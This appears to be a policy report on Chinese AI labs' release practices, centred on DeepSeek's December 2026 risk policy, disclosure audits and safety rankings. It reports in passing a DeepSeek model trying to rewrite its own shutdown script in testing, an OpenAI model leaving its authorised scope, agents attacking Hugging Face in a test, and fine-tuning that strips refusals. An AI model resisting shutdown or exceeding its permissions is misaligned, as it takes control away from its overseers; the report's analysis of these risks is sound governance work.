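# Will Chinese AI Labs Adopt Cautious Release Practices?

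## What cautious release means, and who the developers are

Cautious release refers loosely to the steps a developer can take to keep a large AI model from being misused. The developer can test before release whether the model would help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and hold it back if the results look bad. It can also keep control of the model by running it on its own servers instead of publishing the files for anyone to download. Leading US developers take some of these steps with their frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. Chinese developers have mostly released their models quickly, often as free downloads, and have published little about safety testing.

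That pattern began to shift in the second half of 2026. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the hacking ability of new models, and that Alibaba had not offered its latest flagship for download. On 3 December, DeepSeek set conditions under which it would withhold future models from public download, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). It is unclear whether these steps amount to a real change, what is driving them and whether they will last.

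The answer matters outside China because foreign companies use Chinese models. In one week of July 2026, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) that US firms used through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Fortune (2026) reported this figure and attributed it to price. A million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable, a model of the US developer Anthropic, and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenRouter probably attracts customers who compare prices, so Chinese models' share of the whole market is likely lower. Chinese models have also improved in quality. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard within a day of K3's release in July.

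Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cites the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was found after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually pulled it, but copies still circulate. The same article says that if Chinese labs appear to skip safety testing, US companies can argue for cutting corners themselves, since dangerous models will exist anyway. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has argued against slowing down, saying the United States must keep its lead over China.

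### Open weights and hosted services

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. In an open-weight release, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on the Chinese open-model industry, uses the term this way. Such a release is less open than traditional open-source software because the developer usually keeps the training data and much of the code private. With a hosted service, the developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. The developer can then watch for abuse, ban accounts and fix a weak safeguard for every user at once. Many models are released both as open weights and through a hosted service.

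Some safeguards are lost when a user downloads a model. Filters that scan requests and answers run alongside the model on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy doesn't include them. The copy does keep the refusals trained into the model, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that this requires minimal cost and effort. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect it. Licence terms still apply to downloaded copies, but users may not obey them. The same paper mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited.

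If a developer removes hacking material from the training data, every copy of the model will have the same gap in its abilities. Someone with suitable data and enough computing power could presumably train the skill back in, but that is more work than switching off a refusal. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, called this kind of removal a good balance of cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026).

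### Seven practices under one name

"Cautious release" runs together seven things a lab can do, and a lab that does one of them may do none of the others.

*Testing for dangerous capabilities before launch* requires specialist staff and computing time, and it delays the release somewhat. Outsiders can't see the testing unless the lab tells them about it. The documentation DeepSeek released with its V3.2 model in December 2025 mentioned no such tests, though DeepSeek may have run them without publishing the results, as Transformer acknowledged.

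*Publishing the results* costs little money, but it shows rivals and regulators the model's faults. Outsiders can easily count publications, as the research firm SemiAnalysis did for nine Chinese companies, accepting only specific results for a named model and ignoring general claims of safety training. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies that published nothing could have tested in private. A low count is therefore good evidence that companies aren't publishing results, but weaker evidence that they aren't testing. Accidents are just as hard to see from outside as private tests. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that the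 United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to disclose them publicly either.

*Setting release conditions in advance* means writing down, before anyone knows how a model will turn out, what test result would stop its release. The burden comes later, if a valuable model fails and critics can quote the conditions. Anyone can read the conditions, but outsiders usually can't see whether the people in charge applied them honestly.

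*Staging access* means giving a model first to selected testers, then to customers of the hosted service, and perhaps finally to everyone as a download. The lab gives up early adoption and must find the computing power to serve users in the meantime. The public dates of each stage can be hard to interpret. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The eleven-day gap could be a safety stage or ordinary logistics. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 in August is a clearer case, because the company reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it opened the weights.

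*Reducing a dangerous ability* can also damage related useful skills, because defenders need to find software flaws too. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training material and kept the model's general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the reduction. Outsiders can test the released model, but only Moonshot has the other version, so nobody has verified the drop. K3.1 Pro still scored higher than its predecessor, so the hacking ability of Moonshot's released models increased, though by less than it would have without the reduction.

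*Withholding weights* is immediately visible and may be the step that hurts a Chinese lab most. Open release earns researchers credibility abroad and draws outside programmers to the model. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explained that open release also eases the shortage of advanced chips, because companies with better hardware can host a model when its developer cannot serve everyone. Inc. Russia points out that if DeepSeek withheld its weights, customers who must keep confidential data on their own machines could switch to Alibaba or Moonshot. But the customers who stayed would depend more on DeepSeek's cloud service, so a company can also have a commercial reason to withhold.

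*Delaying a launch* means losing revenue and a place in the rankings, and outsiders notice only if they expected the launch by a certain date. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model because it feared slow service. Delay differs from pacing, which is the deliberate slowing of development or release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses "pacing" more narrowly, for limits on development only, since a lab that postpones public release can still build stronger models privately.

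### The developers

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, counted at least seven developers with highly capable systems and treated their open releases as a threat to US security. Eight companies matter most to whether Chinese labs will adopt cautious release practices.

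- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that the hedge fund High-Flyer finances; ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* found no near-term plan for profit there in January 2025. It publishes weights and runs a cheap hosted service.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family. It has given away the weights of many versions and earns money from API access and cloud computing.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with Alibaba as a lead investor, makes Kimi. Its first models were closed, as Interconnects notes, and it has published weights for its main models since 2025.
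- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It is a start-up that has since listed in Hong Kong, and it usually publishes the weights of its flagships.
- Tencent, the operator of WeChat, builds its Hunyuan ("Hy") models into its messaging and gaming products and also releases open models.
- ByteDance, TikTok's parent, keeps its leading models closed and reaches the public mainly through its chatbot Doubao.
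- MiniMax, another start-up now listed in Hong Kong, took up open releases within months of DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.
- Xiaomi, the phone and electronics maker, publishes its MiMo models as open weights, which Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* lists among the releases that followed R1.

These habits are recent and have changed before. Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, once called open source "a kind of IQ tax", but in June 2025 Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models openly after competitors had won users that way. Moonshot also switched to open releases. These companies seem to treat openness more as a strategy that has worked than as a fixed conviction, though DeepSeek is the most likely exception.

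### The US standard of comparison

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports with some of their major launches. Anthropic has kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability, out of general release and gives it to selected organisations for defensive security work. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Other US conduct has been less cautious. Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, as Özcan and colleagues observed. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*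 reported that OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive around the time the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some US restraint has therefore come from the government and not from the labs. Neither country slowed its output much. NDTV cites a count of 16 models from ten Chinese companies in September 2026 and puts the major US labs at ten to twelve or more, including updates and variants.

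In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive asked for something more demanding than careful release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the growth of capability itself so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, during a test. Training would continue under his plan, but outside evaluators would first be placed inside each company with access like an employee's, a step Anthropic committed to on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek terms with authoritarian states. He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which ChinaTalk puts at six or seven months.

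Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, objects that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be large enough, and that the argument rests more on fear of losing a race than on measurements. If that is right, caution by Chinese labs would remove one justification for US haste but might not change US behaviour. The US record also keeps changing, so comparing Chinese and US labs one practice at a time is safer than asking whether China has "caught up" on safety.

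### Conduct, motive and future behaviour

A lab's conduct is the easiest thing to establish. The release record shows when and where a lab released each model and whether it published the weights. Independent tests show what a released model will do for its users, regardless of the developer's claims, and audits of published documents show how much a lab discloses. None of these sources shows what tests a lab ran in private. A written policy proves that a company adopted it, but only later releases can show whether the company follows it.

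Motive is harder to establish, because different motives can produce the same act. Concern for safety, fear of the law and commercial interest would each explain Alibaba's decision to withhold the Qwen weights. Alibaba sells cloud services, and Ding and Anderson place the decision among moves that followed official warnings and a proposed export ban. Official texts and the effects of earlier regulation help distinguish these motives, mostly through timing. Moonshot announced its reduced model about a week after the Ministry of Commerce published the draft ban. A lab has to filter data before training on them, so Moonshot very probably decided to do so before the draft appeared, although it may have known the draft was coming.

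Forecasts of the labs' future behaviour have to rely on incentives, promises and the judgement of people who know the labs. An analysis of incentives can identify the conditions under which holding a model back would benefit a lab. Insiders know more than outsiders about how their companies decide, but they also have reputations and investors to protect. Promises often don't last in either country. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company would open even its strongest models, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, but in December the company's policy allowed it to withhold them. A Chinese lab would provide strong evidence of lasting caution if it held back a model that it could have released at a profit, under a rule it had written beforehand. DeepSeek's December policy created such a rule but named no model that the company would withhold.

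## What Chinese developers have committed to in writing

Before DeepSeek wrote its own release conditions, Chinese developers' main written promises were two joint pledges from 2024. Both were voluntary and carried no penalty for companies that ignored them.

### The joint pledges of 2024

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, at an AI summit in Seoul. The first sixteen signatories included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find out what harm they could do. They also promised to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to build internal structures for keeping frontier systems secure. The core of the commitments was a set of red lines, or levels of risk a developer must not cross, and a plan for what the company would do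 if a model reached one.

Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). The organisers had approached other Chinese companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter issue on the first months of 2025, counts three Chinese signatories, so two more firms probably joined after the summit.

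Many more signed a domestic version. On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese firms endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance. This trade association has close ties to the industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax, as well as Baidu and Huawei. They made six pledges:

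- to give resources to dedicated safety teams;
- to test models rigorously, for instance by red-teaming;
- to strengthen data security;
- to secure the software and hardware that AI runs on;
- to be more transparent and allow outside oversight;
- to advance research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and robots.

Some of the wording is identical to that of the Seoul Commitments, and Singer thinks the Chinese drafters modeled their text directly on them. The Chinese version includes more on data and infrastructure and adds a line on safety measures for open-source projects, but it puts much less emphasis on red lines. Singer suggests that Beijing was trying to show support for the AI industry after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines could have looked too restrictive. None of the six pledges specifies a test result that would stop a release, so a company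 could keep all six and still publish the weights of a dangerous model.

CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to send it details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluation, so that it could compile good practice for the industry. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluated risk, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. Concordia AI read this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation, although the commitments had no binding enforcement. But the companies were to report to CAICT, so a firm could answer every question without telling the public anything.

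DeepSeek may have followed this pattern. In September 2025 a person familiar with the matter said that the company had evaluated its models internally for frontier risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*. The newspaper added that Chinese companies, unlike US ones, did not announce details of such evaluations. Three months later DeepSeek released V3.2 with documentation that mentioned no dangerous-capability tests. If the source was right, DeepSeek was doing some of the testing it had promised but had done little to meet its transparency pledge.

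The domestic pledge may matter more as an early draft of regulation. Singer points out that the same alliance's working groups, led by CAICT officials, produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that the recommendations later became a basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an alliance document therefore has some reason to expect parts of it to become compulsory.

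### The Shanghai framework

To honour these pledges, a developer would still need a method for deciding when a model is too dangerous. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, proposed one in the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework.

In a technical report published that month, Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the method to existing models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each area, the evaluators considered where the model would run, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible.

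The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks intolerable risk, and a yellow line gives an earlier warning. If a model is below the yellow line, it is in the green zone, and the developer can deploy it as usual and keep monitoring it. If a model is between the yellow and red lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who gets access. If a model is beyond the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. A model's zone depends on the harm it could do, regardless of what competitors have released.

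DeepSeek's December policy refers to the red-line categories of Framework 2.0, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This is the clearest case of a commercial Chinese developer using the framework in its own release rules. But DeepSeek took only part of the framework, since it sorts its models into levels by comparing them with other developers' models.

DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia AI published the results on 25 November 2026, about a week before the policy appeared. An outside evaluation is worth more than a developer's own assurance, but this evaluator was working for DeepSeek and had helped write the framework from which DeepSeek took its red-line categories.

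### What DeepSeek's policy requires

DeepSeek published its *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on 3 December 2026. The 12-page document summarises an internal framework covering both open-weight releases and the company's hosted services. The most detailed account of it is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), from the technology outlet Zhidongxi.

DeepSeek begins by restating its commitment to open weights. It argues that downloadable models speed up research and economic innovation, let outsiders examine how a model behaves, let users keep data under local control, and give defenders tools they can adapt. Exame quotes the company as saying that the choice is usually about the channel and conditions of a release, and seldom about whether to release a model.

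The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception on a large scale to change what people believe or do. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, and it includes models that copy or improve themselves. The list is close to the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, possibly for legal reasons, though the EU's list also includes radiological and nuclear risks.

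In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the Yicai reporter 刘 (2026) uses deception to explain the difference between ability and tendency. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so from one that is also inclined to.

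DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference sets to assign it a level in each of the four areas. The first set is open-weight models, the strongest of which sets the first boundary. The second is frontier models that remain under their developers' control, such as the leading closed models available through an API.

| Level in a risk area | How the model compares | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
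|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or stronger than the best open-weight model, but weaker than the frontier models | Analyse the risk against the red lines, apply safeguards strictly, consider a staged release and obtain the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or stronger than the frontier models | Show through a red-line analysis that a safety margin remains, record it internally and obtain the committee's approval |

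DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without the filters that run on its servers, whatever the model's level. In Concordia AI's evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reports.

Even so, this test may understate what a downloaded model will do. As described, it removes the external filters but leaves the trained-in refusals, which a user can remove by fine-tuning. To find the worst that could happen after release, an evaluator would have to fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals, and would give little weight to whether the original model tended to misbehave.

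DeepSeek must decide separately whether to offer a model through its website and API and whether to publish the model's weights. At L2, it is also supposed to prefer safeguards that keep working after release, which would favour changes to the model itself over filters on a server.

An ethics committee oversees the policy. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek has also promised to keep the teams that evaluate safety separate from the teams that manage releases. That should protect the evaluators from some pressure, but the committee that makes the decision still includes members from the model and product teams.

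DeepSeek also promises to publish, with every general-purpose model it releases, a model card, which is a document describing the model and its limits. The card will contain the usual technical facts and a new confirmation statement. In that statement, DeepSeek must confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy and list the risk areas covered. It must also summarise the results, including those of outside evaluators, and give its main conclusions and its reasons for release.

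DeepSeek can do much less after an open release. It says it will follow news and research about its models and take reports through a public contact channel. Its licence and terms of use will cover the harms in the policy. According to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, it will review the policy at least once a year and update it after important regulatory changes or when new risk-management needs arise.

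### A model that is dangerous in one area

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is weaker than the best open-weight model in three areas (chemistry and biology, manipulation, and loss of control), which makes it L1 in each. But it matches the best closed models at finding and exploiting software flaws, which makes it L3 in cyberattacks. The model might rank well below the leaders on general benchmarks, and DeepSeek would notice the cyberattack risk only because it sets a level for each area separately. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also emphasises this area-by-area approach.

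DeepSeek could still offer this model on its website and through its API, because the special restriction at L3 applies to publishing the weights. It would first analyse the hosted service's cyber risk against its red lines with the server filters running, and could take into account its ability to monitor users and close accounts. If it judged the remaining risk acceptable, it could launch the service. Published accounts differ on whether the committee would also have to approve the launch, though a cautious company would ask it to. Zhidongxi lists the committee's approval among the L2 conditions without limiting it to downloads, while 刘 mentions it only for the release of weights.

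DeepSeek would have to decide separately whether to release the weights. They contain all of the model's abilities, so DeepSeek can't publish them without the hacking skill, and the L3 rating in cyberattacks therefore applies to all of the weights. DeepSeek would test the model in all four areas without server filters, then analyse how far the remaining cyber risk was from the red line. If it found a safety margin, recorded it and obtained the committee's approval, it could publish the weights with a model card. Otherwise users would have access only through the hosted service.

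凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists three responses to an unacceptable risk: pausing the release, using a different version of the model, or removing the dangerous ability. DeepSeek could, for example, train a version without hacking material, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and test that version. If its cyber ability fell between the two reference sets, it would be L2 in that area, and the committee could approve it without the documented margin that L3 requires. If its cyber ability fell below that of the best open-weight model, it would be L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could publish it after the ordinary evaluation.

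DeepSeek could also wait for another developer to publish an open-weight model with stronger hacking skills. If that happened the following spring, DeepSeek could resubmit its original model unchanged and rate it L1, even though it would be no safer than before.

### The trouble with levels that depend on rivals

Suppose a hacking test is scored from 0 to 100, and this year the best closed model scores 80 and the best open one 60. (These scores are invented, and DeepSeek has set no fixed numerical limits.) A DeepSeek model that scores 80 is L3, so the company may publish it only with a documented safety margin. If the best closed model scores 95 a year later and the best open one 85, a DeepSeek model that scores 80 is L1. It now gets the ordinary evaluation instead of the strictest review, although the computer networks it could attack may be no better defended.

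The open-weight developer that takes the most risks most influences this boundary. If Alibaba and Moonshot held back their best models while a less careful company published everything, that company's strongest model would set the L1 boundary at DeepSeek. DeepSeek might also move the boundary itself. If its reference set includes its own earlier releases, each new DeepSeek model could shift the boundary to allow a slightly stronger one.

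The upper boundary also depends on closed developers, most of which are American. DeepSeek compares its models with frontier systems it can access through an API. If US developers kept their most dangerous models away from ordinary customers, DeepSeek might have to leave those models out or estimate their abilities from published results. Leaving them out would lower the boundary for L3 and make the policy stricter. Under its own rules, DeepSeek could therefore become more or less cautious as US developers do.

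The L3 restriction may seldom apply, although it received most of the attention in December. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States. If the gap is similar in each risk area, a typical DeepSeek flagship would be L2 at most. DeepSeek could still produce a model that led in one area, as in the example above, but most strong releases would depend on the committee's approval at L2, where the company must analyse the red lines but need not document a safety margin.

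There is still a good case for relative levels. They track marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models. If anyone can download a model that is better at hacking, DeepSeek prevents little by withholding a weaker one, and researchers and defenders lose the use of it. Relative levels are also easier to assess than absolute ones. Evaluators can give two models the same tasks and see which does better, but it is far harder to say what score makes a serious attack on a power grid likely.

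That case is strongest for a single release. Over a series of releases, each model may add little to the one before, but the total may still grow large. Later models might also be cheaper to run or easier to use, so more people could do harm with them even if they were no more capable. DeepSeek seems to have seen this problem. According to Zhidongxi, its evaluators must record the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty, and the model's marginal and *cumulative* contributions. A serious estimate of cumulative harm would correct much of what is wrong with relative levels, but it is unclear whether a high estimate would change a model's level. DeepSeek also requires no red-line analysis at L1, where a gradual build-up would be hardest to notice.

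The red lines are supposed to set the absolute limit. DeepSeek's policy, as quoted in Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), says that they rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning. This is a fair description of the science, but it leaves the committee a great deal of discretion. Two careful groups of experts could disagree, from the same results, about whether a margin exists or how wide it should be. Zhidongxi also asks how anyone would quantify the margin. 刘 doubts whether companies will strictly enforce promises of this kind when safety conflicts with commercial interests. An L3 model would create that conflict for DeepSeek, because a model at the world frontier would also bring it the most users.

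Outsiders will be able to check only part of this. They can easily check whether a confirmation statement exists, since every general-purpose model released under the policy should have one. The statement has to give the reasons for the release and a summary of the results, but ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis of the safety margin. Readers might learn that the committee found a margin but not how large it was or what assumptions it rested on. If DeepSeek withheld a model entirely, there would be no model card for it, and the public might never learn that the policy had prevented a release.

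### Comparison with a US framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead defines levels by what a model can do. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A rival's release can't lower that rating, so in the invented hacking test, a model that reached the threshold with a score of 80 would still be at the threshold a year later.

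However, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements for a given rating if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI thus considers marginal risk as an exception, after it has assigned a risk level. DeepSeek considers marginal risk when assigning the level, so a model can move to a lower level without any announcement.

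METR (2025), a US organisation that evaluates frontier models, also uses fixed levels in its template, which is based on California's transparency law for frontier AI and the EU code of practice. A developer that follows the template compares its risk assessment with set tiers of systemic risk, then judges whether its safeguards are effective enough for the measured risk.

The two companies differ less in who judges the evidence and how much they publish. OpenAI describes dangerous abilities more concretely than anything DeepSeek is reported to have published about its red lines. But like DeepSeek, OpenAI relies on an internal group to interpret the evidence, leaves the decision to management, and publishes only summaries of its analysis. Fixed thresholds also don't guarantee that a promise will last. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. DeepSeek's policy is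 more detailed on how to decide separately about offering a model for download and as a hosted service, which is the question that matters most for its own models. Its main weakness compared with OpenAI's framework is that DeepSeek has not publicly described any ability that would, by itself, stop it from releasing a model's weights.

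## How much safety work they disclose

DeepSeek has promised to publish evaluation results with every general-purpose model, which Chinese developers have very rarely done. The broadest evidence on past practice is an October 2026 count by SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm. It covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Only 31 of the models, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model. Nine, or 1.1% of all 857, had one available by launch.

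### What SemiAnalysis counted

According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis listed 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded when each became public, under what licence, and whether its weights were available. The researchers then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted a result if it gave a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

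The researchers did not count general claims. DeepSeek, for instance, says in a public document on how it trains its models that it carries out safety evaluations and red-teaming, but the document doesn't link this work to particular models or give the results. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with such general claims.

The 3.6% figure depends heavily on what counts as a release. Developers often publish a model in several sizes, plus versions for chat or coding, and SemiAnalysis did not apply the main model's result to the others. A company that publishes a flagship in ten versions and reports thorough safety tests only on the largest would score 10%, while a company that reports the same tests on a flagship with no variants would score 100%, although it has done no more safety work. Companies also name their versions differently,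 so SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank them. Alibaba, with its many Qwen versions, could rank low even if it tested its models as well as everyone else.

Including old models probably lowers the figure too. Models from 2021 and 2022 could give an attacker little help, and few developers in any country published dangerous-capability tests then. A percentage for recent flagships alone would better reflect how Chinese labs behave now.

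But the number of results is small whatever the denominator. Nine companies published 31 results in almost six years, or about three and a half each, and nine results by launch day, or one each. The criterion was also generous, since a toxicity score counted as much as a test of whether the model could help make a biological weapon. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. That finding is better evidence than the 3.6%, because variants and old models can't account for it.

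Twenty-two of the 31 results came out after launch, when users of an open-weight model would already have copies.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for US developers. Its method would presumably produce low percentages for some of them too, because they also release small models and variants. A fair comparison needs an audit that applies the same criteria to developers in both countries.

### The AI Safety Index

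The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies against absolute standards, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

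| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
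| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |

The French company Mistral came last with 0.33, so nationality doesn't explain the whole ranking. Even the leaders got mediocre grades. The reviewers complained that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

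*Risk assessment* bears most directly on cautious release because it covers the tests a company has run on its current flagship model. All three Chinese companies failed. The institute looked for published evaluations of biological and chemical risk, cyberattacks, autonomous AI research, scheming and manipulation. It found none for DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Anthropic, by comparison, had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get help with weapons from Claude Opus 4.7, tested variants without refusal training, and published its conclusions.

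Z.ai's GLM-5 is a less clear-cut case. The institute recorded that Z.ai had released the same version that went through its final safety evaluations, but found no details of those evaluations. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same benchmark in its assessment of cyber risk. Z.ai presented its score as an achievement without saying what it implied for release, and the institute did not accept it as risk assessment.

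The *safety frameworks* domain covers a company's published rules for handling dangerous models. None of the three Chinese companies had any, but the reviewers graded Z.ai and Alibaba slightly higher than DeepSeek because those two had dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek's December policy has since removed the main reason for its F. The reviewers also criticised the companies' "complete passivity" in leaving extreme risks to the government.

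Z.ai and Alibaba did best on *current harms*, where their C- put them ahead of Meta and xAI. Grades in this domain depend largely on safety benchmarks and recorded incidents, and less on what a company publishes about its own testing. Part of the gap in the other domains may therefore come from a reluctance to publish. Alibaba's benchmark results surprised the reviewers, who also gave it credit for disclosing its model's tendencies to misbehave.

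The institute also sent every company a 35-question survey on topics such as external testing and internal safety practices. Z.ai and four of the five US companies replied, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Those two could easily have used the survey to report any private testing, although the institute published the answers it received.

Z.ai and DeepSeek had each received a D the previous winter, so both grades had fallen by July. The index's evidence ends in June, two months before Chinese developers began staging releases and reducing their models' hacking ability. The index is a useful baseline for judging those steps, but it can't show whether disclosure has improved since.

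### What counts as an answer at Stanford

The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures only whether a developer has published enough to answer specific queries about its model. Scorers award one point or none for each indicator, and they apply this standard strictly. In CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek received four points on the first fifteen indicators, all about training data.

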